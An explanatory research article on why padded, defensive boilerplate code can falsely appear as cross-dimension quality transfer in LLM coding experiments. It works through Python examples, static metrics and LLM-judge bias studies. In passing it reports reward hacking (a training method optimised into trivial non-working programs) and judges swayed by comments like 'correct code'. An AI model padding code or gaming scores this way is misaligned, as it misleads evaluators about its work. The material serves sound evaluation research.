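# Defensive boilerplate and verbosity mistaken for transfer between code quality dimensions

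## What is being tested, and how can extra code give a false positive?

When a large language model writes good code, it is hard to know whether it has a general grasp of what a program needs or is only following the instruction it was given. One way to find out is to train or prompt a model on a single aspect of quality, such as readability, and then score its code on aspects that nobody mentioned, such as error handling. An improvement on those other aspects is called *cross-dimension transfer*. This test can give a false positive, because a model that just adds more comments and checks can score higher on many aspects at once while its programs get no better, and in some cases get worse.

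### Quality as a set of separate scores

A program can give the right answers and still be slow, insecure or hard for the next programmer to follow. The second edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO, 2023) therefore divides software quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. arc42's summary, *ISO/IEC 25010*, describes maintainability as how effectively and efficiently maintainers can modify a system, and reliability as how well the system performs its functions over a given period under given conditions.

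Studies of machine-written code use fewer categories. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, keeps four and never merges them into one score: correctness, readability together with maintainability, efficiency, and security. It leaves out reliability, which is rarely measurable on tasks the size of one function or one repository. This omission matters for transfer because error handling belongs largely under reliability. An experimenter with no direct measure of reliability will be tempted to count outward signs, such as whether the code contains any error handling.

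A *quality dimension* is one separately scored property of code, at whatever grain the experimenter chooses: error handling, readability, efficiency, security.

### Exceptions, checks and comments

Programmers divide a program into functions, which are named pieces of code that take some input and return a result. The examples below are in Python, which raises an *exception* when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as dividing by zero or opening a file that does not exist. Python then abandons the instruction and looks for code that handles that kind of error. If there is none, the program stops and prints the type of the error and the line where it occurred.

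To deal with an error, the programmer puts the lines that might fail in a `try` block and adds an `except` block, or *handler*, which specifies a type of exception and the instructions to run if it occurs. The handler doesn't catch exceptions of other types. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the Python documentation, explains that a handler for the type `Exception` catches almost everything. This is a *blanket handler*. The chapter advises programmers to be as specific as they can and to let unexpected exceptions through, and its example of a handler for `Exception` prints the error and then raises it again. A blanket handler that neither prints the error nor raises it again leaves a *swallowed exception*, an error that the code catches and hides while the program keeps running. Stopping can be more useful to a newcomer, because the program then shows a message that points to the fault.

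*Validation* means checking data before using it, for example confirming that an age is a number. Data from outside the program usually needs it. *Redundant validation* checks something that the types, the caller or an earlier check already guarantees.

Comments are notes for human readers and do not change what the program does. PEP 8, Python's style guide, gives two example comments for the line `x = x + 1`. "Increment x" is distracting because it only repeats what the code shows, while "Compensate for border" can be useful because it gives a reason that the code does not contain.

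### The transfer test

The experimenter first picks a named dimension, say readability, and sets aside at least one *unnamed dimension*, which must stay out of both the training and the prompt. Next comes the intervention. Then the altered model and the untouched one write code for the same tasks, and the experimenter scores both sets of programs on the unnamed dimension. The quantity of interest is the difference in average score:

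gain on the unnamed dimension = score of the altered model − score of the untouched model

The intervention can be training or a prompt. SVEN, one of the methods that *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) reviews, used about 1,600 curated examples to train security "prefixes", strings of numbers that steer a model's output. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a defensive programming prompt that lists awkward inputs for a coding agent to try (empty values, malformed types, very large inputs) and calls for guards at the program's entry points. The same prompt includes instructions to keep the guards minimal, non-redundant and in the style of the surrounding code. An experimenter who used it could not count tidier guards as transfer, because the prompt already covers tidiness. Experimenters need to read the whole prompt, not just its title, to check that it doesn't mention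 the dimension they are testing for transfer.

Correctness needs to be checked throughout. Kadam treats it as a control, reasoning that a technique that improves readability by breaking the program has not improved quality. *Bridging Generation and Training* reports such a case. When the developers of REAL, a training method that rewards code for passing both tests and automatic quality checks, optimised the quality signal alone, it produced trivial programs that did not work.

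Few experiments get as far as the comparison: only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality dimension beyond their target.

In a positive result, the model's error handling improves even though nobody told the model anything about it, so the intervention must have changed something that affects both error handling and the dimension it targeted. Advocates of the test would like this shared cause to be better judgement, meaning a greater tendency to work out what each program needs and write that. If they are right, training on one dimension is an efficient way to improve the rest, and the result suggests that the model has something like a general concern for quality.

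It is reasonable to infer a shared cause, but a *general habit of writing more* would also explain the same numbers. Good readable code often has comments and descriptions, so a model that learns from examples of it, or is asked to write it, may conclude that people want longer, more careful-looking code. It then adds checks and handlers along with the comments. *Defensive boilerplate* means checks, handlers and fallbacks that a model adds by habit, whether or not the failure they guard against can occur. It is one kind of *padding*, which is any added code or comment that raises a score without making the program better.

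Language models write unneeded defensive code even without any quality training. Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher, complained in an October post that they are "mortally terrified of exceptions", and suspected that the reward-based stage of their training was the cause. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer, and offers a sample instruction against error handling for situations that cannot happen. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found unneeded precautions of some kind in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs on a benchmark for coding agents, depending on the model. An intervention can therefore produce a false positive merely by strengthening a habit the model already has.

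### Three functions

For example, a server program might read a settings file when it starts. The file must include a port, the number of the channel on which the server accepts connections. At start-up, the program checks that the port is present and is a whole number in the permitted range, and exits if it isn't. Another part of the program needs the port later.

**Version A** looks it up:

```python
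def get_port(config):
    return config["port"]
```

Here `config` is a dictionary, a table of names and values, and the second line returns the value stored under the name "port".

**Version B** does the same job:

```python
def get_port(config):
    """Get the port number from the configuration.

    Returns the port, or 8080 if it cannot be read.
    """
    try:
        # Check that config is a dictionary
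        if not isinstance(config, dict):
            raise TypeError("config must be a dictionary")
        # Get the port from the config
        port = config["port"]
        # Check that the port is an integer
        if not isinstance(port, int):
            raise TypeError("port must be an integer")
        # Return the port
        return port
    except Exception:
        # Use the default port if anything goes wrong
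        return 8080
```

A and B return the same number for every configuration that gets past start-up, but B takes nineteen lines to do it. The comments inside its function restate the code beneath them. Its type checks repeat what the program established at start-up, and nobody sees their error messages because the blanket handler at the bottom catches the errors. The text in triple quotation marks, a *docstring*, is the most defensible addition. PEP 8 calls for one on every public function, and this one at least mentions the fallback to 8080.

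Suppose that a programmer, or a model, misspells the key and writes `config["prot"]`. Version A fails the first time it runs. Python raises a `KeyError`, which the Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions* defines as the error for a missing dictionary key. The message shows the word `prot` and the line it came from, so the repair takes a minute. Version B, with the same misspelling, returns 8080 every time. This seems fine on a developer's laptop, where the port may well be 8080 anyway. On a server whose settings call for port 9000, the program listens on the wrong port and prints no explanation. Start-up validation cannot catch this, because the settings file is correct and the fault is in the function. Version B therefore guards against bad settings that the start-up check has already ruled out, and it hides the one mistake that can still easily happen.

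**Function C** belongs to a different program, a command-line tool whose user types the location of a report:

```python
def read_report(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as file:
            return file.read()
    except FileNotFoundError:
        raise SystemExit(f"No report at {path}. Check the path and try again.")
```

This handler is worth having because people mistype paths and delete files. An earlier check could not rule out a missing file, since the file can be deleted between the check and the attempt to open it. The handler catches only the missing-file error, prints a single line with the path in it, and ends the program with a status that signals failure. The benefit is modest, as Python's own error would also have included the path, but the user gets a sentence to act on instead of a technical trace. If the file exists but the user lacks permission to read it, Python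 raises a different error, which this handler does not catch.

C also has more code than the task strictly requires, since it would read existing files just as well without the `try`. Counting lines or handlers therefore can't distinguish it from B. The difference depends on facts outside the added lines: what the program has already checked, where the data comes from, and whether the code can do anything useful about the failure. Anthropic's sample instruction sets much the same boundary, at user input and external services, and tells the model to trust internal code.

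### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations predict different results if an experimenter prompts a model for readability and gives it both the port and the report tasks.

| Task | If judgement improved | If the habit of writing more grew |
|---|---|---|
| Port lookup (failure already ruled out) | Code like A; fewer checks than before if the untouched model wrote B | Code like B |
| Reading the report (failure possible) | A handler for the missing file, as in C | A handler, quite possibly a blanket one |

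The two explanations predict nearly the same result on the report task, so a set of similar tasks will show a gain under either one. Their predictions differ on the port lookup, where a model with better judgement leaves code out. They also differ on program length. A habit of adding code lengthens nearly all programs, while better judgement lengthens some and shortens others, so the average could rise or fall. A gain on six unnamed dimensions at once is weaker evidence of a general concern for quality than it seems, because a general habit of adding things would also produce it.

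Both changes can happen in the same model, and the experimenter then has to work out how much of the gain comes from each.

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, 50 are like the port lookup and 50 are like the report, and the score credits any program that contains a handler. The unmodified model writes handlers for 25 of the report tasks and none of the port tasks, so it scores 25. A model with improved judgement handles all 50 report tasks properly, leaves the port tasks alone, and scores 50. A model that has only learned to pad puts a blanket handler in every program and scores 100. Both gains look like transfer, but the worse model's gain is three times as large.

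The untouched model in that example adds unrealistically few needless handlers, given what Karpathy and Anthropic describe. If it also put them in 30 of the port tasks, its starting score would rise to 55. The model with improved judgement would still score 50, so its score would be five points lower even though it had removed 30 useless handlers and added 25 useful ones.

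## Why do automatic code metrics rise when code is padded?

A *static metric* is a number that a tool computes from the text of the code without running it. Counting the programs that contain a handler, as in the 100-task example, is about the simplest one. Researchers like static metrics because they are easy to compute and give the same result every time. Most depend on the amount of text, so padding changes them, though not all in the same direction.

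### Handlers, checks and comments

A metric that counts handlers rises whenever a model adds one, whether or not the code needs it. Version B of the port function has one handler and two type checks, while version A has neither.

*Comment density*, the proportion of comments in a piece of code, has the same weakness. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation of an open-source tool for Python, defines three formulas for it. The first divides comment lines by all lines (26% for version B), and the second divides them by lines that contain code (50%). The third adds multi-line strings, such as docstrings, to the comments and divides by all lines (47%). Version A scores zero on all three. Each formula gives a comment that explains a decision the same weight as one that repeats the line below it. *Quality Analysis of Source Code Comments* (2013) similarly criticized the comment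 ratio as a measure of documentation because it counts copyright notices and commented-out code.

### Branches and nesting

*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one, and a lower figure is supposed to be better. Radon adds one for each `if`, loop, `and`, `or`, `except` and `assert` (a statement that stops the program if a condition is false). It doesn't count comments. Version A has a complexity of 1, while Version B has a complexity of 4 because its two type checks and its handler each add one.

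In 2017 SonarSource, a company that makes code analysis tools, introduced *cognitive complexity*, a metric that gives extra weight to nested decisions and to breaks in the normal flow of a program. Under SonarSource's rules, version A scores 0 and version B scores 3. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 human ratings of 427 pieces of code, in which cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how hard they found it. The results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

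Both metrics penalize padding made of checks and handlers, but they penalize useful handlers just as much. Function C, which reads a report, has a cyclomatic complexity of 3 in Radon, because the `with` statement that opens the file adds one and so does the handler. Deleting the handler would lower the score to 2 and make the program worse. A model can therefore improve its complexity score by leaving errors unhandled. It can even delete the code altogether, and Kadam reports that deleted code has received a perfect maintainability score.

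### The Maintainability Index

The *Maintainability Index* combines several of these numbers into one. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, traces it to work that Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister presented in 1992. They asked engineers to rate the maintainability of a small number of Hewlett-Packard systems written in C and Pascal, calculated 40 metrics for each system, and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. Toolmakers later adopted the coefficients without recalibrating them for other languages.

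Microsoft's *Code metrics* gives the formula that its Visual Studio programming environment uses:

MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) / 171)

A higher result is better. G is the cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines of code, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is the *Halstead volume*, which is the total number of operators and operands in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones.

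Radon's formula has one more term inside the brackets:

\+ 50 sin(√(2.4 C))

C is the percentage of comment lines. Radon converts it to radians as if it were an angle in degrees, and so does another metrics tool, kimun.

To see what the extra term does, take version B without its docstring and comments. That leaves ten lines of code with a cyclomatic complexity of 4. If keywords and punctuation are operators, and names and values are operands, the function has 49 symbols, 26 of them different. V is then 49 × log₂ 26, or about 230. Both formulas give the same result:

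100 × (171 − 28.3 − 0.9 − 37.3) / 171 ≈ 61

Restoring the five comments leaves Microsoft's score at 61, as long as L counts only lines that contain code. In Radon's formula, 5 of the 15 lines are now comments, so C is 33%, or 0.58 radians. The comment term is about 46, and the index rises from 61 to 88.

| Version B without its docstring | Microsoft's formula | Radon's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lines of code, no comments | 61 | 61 |
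| The same code with five comments | 61 | 88 |

Version A scores 82 on both formulas, so the comments are enough to put B ahead on Radon's formula. Adding the docstring raises B's score to 90, because Radon counts multi-line strings as comments by default. Tools differ in which symbols they count as operators, so their output will differ from these figures, and with functions this short the ranking may change too. The effect of the comments does not depend on how operators are counted. In Radon's formula, the comment term is never negative, and it grows until comments make up 59% of the lines.

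The effect of comments on the score depends on the unit of C. The tool big-code-analysis, which also calculates a version with comments, puts the plain percentage into the sine. Its comment term is −49 when 10% of the lines are comments, +40 at 30%, and −50 at 50%, where Radon's formula gives +50. Its developers previously used a fraction between 0 and 1, which would have given +44 at 50%, but changed it because they thought the original definition required a percentage. An experimenter who knows only that a tool "includes comments" therefore cannot predict whether more comments will raise or lower the score.

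In *The Software Maintainability Index Revisited*, Welker (2001) allowed the version of the index that includes comments only if a person had first judged most of the comments correct and appropriate. Automatic scoring skips that step. Someone who still wants to use the index can at least choose a tool that reports one figure without comments, one for the comments alone, and their sum, as Verifysoft's *Measurement of Maintainability Index (MI) with Testwell CMT++ and CMTJava* describes.

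Even without comments, the index mostly measures size. Of the 21 points that separate version A from the uncommented version B, about 15 come from the number of lines, nearly 6 from the volume and only 0.4 from the additional branches. Van Deursen's main objection is that volume, complexity and line count all rise with size, so a plain line count would be simpler and easier to interpret. Microsoft's colour scheme doesn't distinguish A from B, because it marks every score from 20 to 100 green.

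### Warnings and issues per thousand lines

*Linters* are programs that search code for suspicious patterns and print a warning for each one. Many have a rule against blanket handlers. Pylint, a linter for Python, warns about `except Exception` in version B and, by default, about the missing docstring in version A. Each version gets one warning, but only B's concerns a fault that could send a server to the wrong port. If the experimenter turns off the documentation rules, A has no warnings and B still has one.

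The choice of tool also affects the results. Kadam cites a study in which two security analysers examined the same machine-written code. Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of the programs, and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%.

Longer programs have more places for something to go wrong, so researchers often divide the number of issues by the number of lines. Padding can then lower the rate without fixing anything. Suppose a program has 4 issues in 100 lines, or 40 per thousand, and a model adds 30 lines that have no issues but do nothing useful. The program now has 4 issues in 130 lines, or about 31 per thousand, which looks like an improvement of almost a quarter.

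The score can improve even when the added lines contain a new issue. With one more issue, the program has 5 issues in 130 lines, or about 38 per thousand, which is lower than before. In general, added code lowers the figure whenever it has fewer issues per line than the existing code.

The same thing happens with the two versions of the port function. With Pylint's default settings, version A has one warning in 2 lines, or 500 per thousand lines, and version B has one in 19 lines, or 53 per thousand. Counting issues without dividing by length avoids this problem, but it puts models that write longer programs for good reasons at a disadvantage.

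### How one habit produces several gains

The table collects the results for the two versions. For the Maintainability Index it uses the symbol count from the worked example.

| Metric | Version A | Version B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of handlers | 0 | 1 | B |
| Number of type checks | 0 | 2 | B |
| Comments as a share of all lines | 0% | 26% | B |
| Maintainability Index, Radon's formula | 82 | 90 | B |
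| Pylint warnings per thousand lines | 500 | 53 | B |
| Pylint warnings | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Maintainability Index, Microsoft's formula | 82 | 61 | A |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 4 | A |
| Cognitive complexity | 0 | 3 | A |

An experimenter might train a model on efficiency and test whether its code also improves in other ways. The experimenter chooses one metric for each of these other dimensions: handler count for error handling, comment density for documentation, Radon's index for maintainability, and warnings per thousand lines for general code health. The model writes A before training and B afterwards. All four metrics improve because of the same change, so the experimenter could mistake the improvement for broad cross-dimension transfer.

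Another experimenter comparing the same two versions might measure maintainability with Microsoft's index and readability with cognitive complexity, and would conclude that training on efficiency had damaged both. Both experimenters could be acting in good faith, because each metric is a common choice for its dimension, but using just one per dimension hides the disagreement. Kadam mentions a similar disagreement in experiments with MaintainCoder, a system for generating maintainable code, where the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions.

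It would help to choose the metrics before seeing any results, include at least one that padding makes worse, and report the code's length. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark for coding agents, goes further and scores verbosity directly.

### Size in human and machine-written code

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, September 2026) shows how much of the variation in these metrics comes from size. It compares 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C with machine-written versions meant to do the same job. Three models per language wrote these versions from each human function's docstring and signature (its name and inputs). The models, which were old by the time of publication, were GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages.

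The human functions were about twice as long as the models' on average and had more branches. The models' functions scored better on the Maintainability Index.

| Language | Lines of code, human / models | Cyclomatic complexity, human / models | Maintainability Index, human / models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 60.6 / 68.5 |
| Java | 14.1 / 7.8 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 59.8 / 66.7 |
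| C | 26.4 / 11.4 | 6.0 / 3.3 | 52.1 / 62.2 |

Improta and colleagues do not treat the models' higher index as a sign of better engineering. They used Microsoft's version, which goes up automatically when functions are shorter and have fewer branches.

The researchers also tested whether the structural metrics could predict how many defects the linters would report. For human-written Java, the correlation between the Maintainability Index and the number of reported defects was −0.51, so functions with a higher index tended to have fewer reported defects. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.) After the researchers adjusted for the number of lines, this correlation was −0.01. The correlation for cyclomatic complexity fell from about 0.49 to 0.13, and for Halstead volume from about 0.49 to 0.05. Security results were even harder to predict. After the adjustment,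 no structural metric's correlation with the total number of security findings was stronger than 0.21 in either direction.

A few relationships held even among functions of equal length, but each was specific to one model, language or type of defect. In DeepSeek-Coder's Python, for example, functions with a lower Halstead volume had more design defects, apparently because the model often produced empty class-like scaffolding. All these tests counted linter warnings rather than failures in use, so the study shows only that complexity metrics add little to line counts for predicting other static metrics. It did not measure whether the code worked, because the researchers had no tests for functions on this scale.

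Improta and colleagues think the human functions were longer because the models left out functionality, including error handling, edge cases and input validation. This is plausible, since a docstring and a signature contain little information about what can go wrong in the rest of a project. But it is still an interpretation of the size difference. The researchers did not check each function to see which handlers were missing or whether they were needed, and some of the human code may well have been padding too.

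If they are right, however, these models had the opposite of the problem Karpathy complained about. When a model omits necessary checks, an intervention that makes its code longer could bring a real improvement. So an increase in length is a reason to investigate a reported gain, but not enough to dismiss it.

Warnings about blanket exception handlers show how exposure affects defect counts. In Java, catching exceptions too generally was among the five most frequent defects in human-written code, with about 10,000 cases, but it was not in the top five for any of the models. The models may have written more careful handlers, or they may have written fewer handlers, which would also reduce the warnings because a function without one cannot trigger them.

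Improta and colleagues guarded against near-empty programs when they built CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks on which the original models tended to produce defects or vulnerabilities. A program counts as clean only if it has no findings and reaches at least 10% of the human version's line count or Halstead volume. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. Its functions were much closer to human length than the earlier models' were, at 99% of it in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Its total number of defects was also close to the human total, at 933 against 947. Machine-written code is therefore not always as short as the earlier models' functions were.

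In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (March 2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues found only small structural differences between human and AI code, which seems at first to contradict the main result. They searched public projects for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the functions and files each comment referred to. They compared these with human code from the same project and in the same language, written before the first sign of AI use. They matched 36,855 functions and similar units, and 7,471 whole files.

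Mao and colleagues also matched the code on length. The human code normally had to be within 20% of the AI code's line count, with looser limits for very short functions and where no close match existed. This removes most of the size difference, so the study cannot show whether AI code is longer or shorter than human code for the same task. Its small differences in complexity are what one would expect if size drives these metrics, as the September study found. The differences may also be small because, as Mao and colleagues suggest, developers edit the models' code to fit the surrounding code before saving it.

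Even at similar lengths, the AI files had a higher proportion of comments. Part of this difference could come from how the researchers chose the files, since only the AI files had to contain a comment about AI.

AI code also had fewer CodeQL alerts, at 10.04 per thousand lines against 13.56 for human code. Extra lines probably do not explain the whole gap, because the AI and human code were similar in length. But comments could have replaced some of the code, leaving less for CodeQL to flag. Exception problems, including uncaught errors and swallowed exceptions, made up a larger share of the alerts in AI code. They were not necessarily more common per thousand lines, because AI code had fewer alerts overall.

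## Do judges give higher marks to longer and more defensive code?

Human readers can distinguish useful additions from padding, which most static metrics can't do, but reading thousands of programs is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares pieces of code. Surface features also affect judges' scores, though less predictably than they affect static metrics, since some kinds of added text raise the scores and others lower them.

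### How a judge scores a quality dimension

The experimenter writes a prompt that names the dimension, usually defines it, and asks for a verdict on the code. The verdict can be a number, a yes or no, or a ranking of several candidates, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), for example, Simões and Venson told nine models to act as a senior Java engineer and give each file a readability score from 0 to 100, with a short explanation. To score error handling instead, an experimenter would change only the name and definition of the dimension.

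How a quality is defined affects how the judge should treat padding. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, counts conciseness as part of readability, so a judge that followed that definition would give padded code lower marks. A prompt that defines good error handling as "catches exceptions and covers edge cases" gives the judge a reason to reward every handler, even unnecessary ones.

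An experimenter can ask a judge to score several dimensions in one prompt or use a separate prompt for each. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate prompts for its main results to avoid *halo effects*, in which a rater's overall impression of something influences the scores for its individual qualities. Psychologists have documented these effects in human raters since 1920.

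### How one judge can create gains on every dimension

A simple model shows what a halo effect would do to a transfer test. Suppose that each score has two parts:

score on dimension d = q(d) + h(d) × g

Here q(d) is the score the code deserves on that dimension, g is the judge's general impression of the code, and h(d) is the fraction of that impression that leaks into the score. The gain after an intervention is then

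gain on dimension d = change in q(d) + h(d) × change in g

Suppose that training a model for readability makes its code easier to read but changes nothing else. The clearer names and comments raise the judge's general impression by 2 points, and a quarter of that carries over to every other score. The scores for error handling, efficiency and security each rise by half a point, although the code hasn't improved in any of these. A real improvement in the dimension being trained is therefore enough to produce false transfer without any padding, and padding that impresses the judge would do the same.

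The same change in g contributes to all three gains from one judge, so they are not independent evidence. Testing more programs reduces random error but not g's contribution, so the false gain only looks more certain.

Separate prompts stop the judge from copying one score into the next, but the same model still reads the same code each time.

Most evidence on the size of the transfer between quality dimensions comes from outside programming. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 judges score several traits of student essays, and measured how strongly the trait scores correlated after a statistical model removed the part explained by the essays' overall quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and about 0.26 on another. The average judge was thus about as prone to halo effects as the human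 group with the higher correlations.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how well a judge's scores on individual criteria predict its overall verdict. The scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The rest was either random or came from something the criteria did not cover.

Simões and Venson's study provides weak evidence that halo effects occur with code. They renamed the variables and methods in 12 Java classes after vegetables and spices, leaving the code's structure and behaviour unchanged. Across 1,080 explanations, remarks praising the structure fell from 1,030 to 599, and those praising the error handling fell from 65 to 20. But each explanation was limited to 450 characters, so complaints about the names may have crowded out other remarks. Criticism of the structure also fell,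 from 125 remarks to 74, which crowding would explain better than a halo effect.

Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on a text classification task and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

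### Changing how code looks but not what it does

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges react to superficial changes. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem, and deleted all the comments. They then made six altered versions of each program. Four had new comments, one had random 24-letter variable names, and one had an extra function that the program never called. None of these changes affected what the program did. Six judges read the task and the code, then decided whether the code was correct.

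The table gives the percentage of Python programs that two of the judges accepted as correct. In each cell, the first figure is for correct programs and the second for incorrect ones.

| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 / 36.9 | 79.7 / 36.5 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2 / 49.0 | 88.1 / 48.2 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6 / 39.2 | 81.3 / 39.8 |
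| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6 / 29.0 | 76.0 / 32.2 |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5 / 17.5 | 68.8 / 23.5 |
| Random 24-letter names | 87.3 / 44.6 | 84.3 / 48.2 |
| One unused function | 77.7 / 32.8 | 81.6 / 43.2 |

The comment "correct code" raised acceptance the most. Its effect was even larger on Llama 3.1 70B, which accepted 16.5% of the incorrect Python programs without the comment and 41.9% with it. Comments that misdescribed the task lowered acceptance, with an average shift of 15.3 percentage points across all judges and languages. The effect of a comment evidently depends on its content, so a confident docstring may help a padded program, while an inaccurate one may hurt it.

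Long random names raised acceptance modestly in 80% of cases. In a follow-up with Gemini on Python, one-letter names lowered acceptance, names of two or more letters raised it, and the effect grew with length up to 48 letters. This result concerns correctness and didn't hold for readability, where Simões and Venson's vegetable names lowered nearly all the scores, in one case by 79%.

Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect, as GPT-4o accepted fewer programs and Gemini accepted more. Adding more had a clearer effect in the follow-up with Gemini. Eight unused functions lengthened the average correct program from 327 characters to 1,938 and raised acceptance of correct programs from 79.7% to 89.3%, and of incorrect ones from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues see this as consistent with a bias towards length, but say they cannot separate length from apparent complexity. The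 unused functions also came from correct solutions to other problems, so the judge may have been responding to competent-looking code. None of the additions was specifically a handler or a redundant check, so this is indirect evidence about defensive boilerplate.

Asking Gemini to write test cases and then assess the code against them helped somewhat. The average shift fell from 5.2 points to 4.2 for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for incorrect ones. Misleading comments lost most of their effect, but the phrase "correct code" still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 before. Gemini's accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

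Simões and Venson tested readability more directly by deleting the comments from their Java classes. More than half of the 108 average scores (nine models times 12 classes) did not change and nine rose, whereas scores should have fallen throughout if judges simply rewarded comments. One class, `Month`, shrank from 526 lines to 177, and seven of the nine models gave it the same score as before. Its comments were the official documentation of a Java library, so they were probably better than those a model would write to pad its code. If removing them had little effect on the scores, adding comments as padding may not raise readability scores much.

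### Telling the judge that an answer is long

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed only how the prompt described the code. They asked judges to choose the better answer in 5,352 pairs of answers to programming problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. For the verbosity test, a note in the prompt described the first answer as extended and highly detailed and the second as concise and to the point, whatever their actual lengths. The paper's overview describes a long self-justifying note attached to the first answer, but the prompts it lists contain only this label. Other notes gave the first answer different descriptions.

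They tested the two open models with the correct answer first and again with it second. This shows how often a judge chose the labelled answer when it was wrong. The table gives the code generation results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialized in code.

| Description of the first answer | Chosen when correct | Chosen when incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 27.9% |
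| Detailed step-by-step reasoning | 73.8% | 68.4% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 86.9% | 83.2% |
| Confident and constructive in tone | 92.6% | 91.6% |

The verbosity label made the judge about half as likely to choose the first answer, which is the opposite of a preference for length. But the label about step-by-step reasoning, which also suggests a longer answer, made the judge more likely to choose it. Whether the answer was correct made little difference in any row.

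Qwen3-4B moved in the same direction on verbosity, but less strongly, and gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases. A GPT model's accuracy on code generation fell from 80.0% to 70.0% when the correct answer had the verbosity label. To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the correct answer first, so the fall could reflect a bias against verbosity or just worse judgement.

Running a judge twice and comparing its verdicts would not have revealed the problem. When GPT chose between unit tests, the verbosity label lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.7% but raised the proportion of repeated verdicts that agreed from 69.9% to 78.6%.

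These results suggest that a comment or an accompanying message can affect a judge through its wording as well as its length. They concern a label, so they don't show how judges treat code that really is longer.

### Where judges and developers disagree

A judge's preference for detailed code would matter less if developers shared it. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) introduced TRACE, a framework for comparing judges' preferences with developers'. They collected about 500 pairs of responses for each of three settings, which were completions that appear while a developer types, chat answers, and edits made on instruction. A developer had already chosen one response from each pair, and thirteen judges then chose from the same pairs. The judges included general models such as GPT-5, models trained for judging, and reward models, which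 give each response a single number.

The best judge matched the developer's choice in 68% of cases for completions, 67% for chat and 56% for edits, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures leave out cases in which a judge changed its choice when the two responses swapped places. On a sample of 30 pairs per setting, the majority choice of a group of human annotators matched the developer's in 83% of cases for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits.

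To find out what lay behind the choices, Mittal and colleagues first drew up ten rubric items for each setting, based on differences that GPT-4o listed and reasons that three engineers gave. GPT-5.1 then marked which response in each pair satisfied each item better. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

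In this equation, p is the probability of choosing a given response. Each s is 1 if that response satisfies the item better, −1 if the other one does, and 0 if they are equal. The coefficient β is the item's weight. The gap is a judge's weight minus the developers' weight.

In chat, four judges gave significantly more weight than developers to clear, detailed explanations of code. GPT-5's gap was 0.355, so a better explanation multiplied its odds of choosing a response by about 1.4 times as much as it multiplied a developer's. Mittal and colleagues say judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones, but the rubric item describes detail and clarity, not word count. The gap appeared even though the judges were prompted to ignore length. Chat answers were typically about 50 times as long as completions, so an experimenter could avoid some of this effect by giving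 the judge only the code.

Outside chat, the pattern is different.

| Setting | Explanation, documentation and explicitness | Error handling |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Five judges gave explicit, self-explanatory code less weight than developers did | No significant gap |
| Chat | Four judges gave detailed explanations more weight | No item specifically about handlers |
| Edits | Two judges gave documentation and explicitness less weight, one gave them more | No significant gap on the robustness item |

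The item for edits covers detailed documentation, and its example of good code has a comment and a descriptive variable name. On this item, developers sometimes wanted more comments than the judges did. Mittal and colleagues also show one edit where the developer chose the version with more comments but less robust code, while the judge chose the other version.

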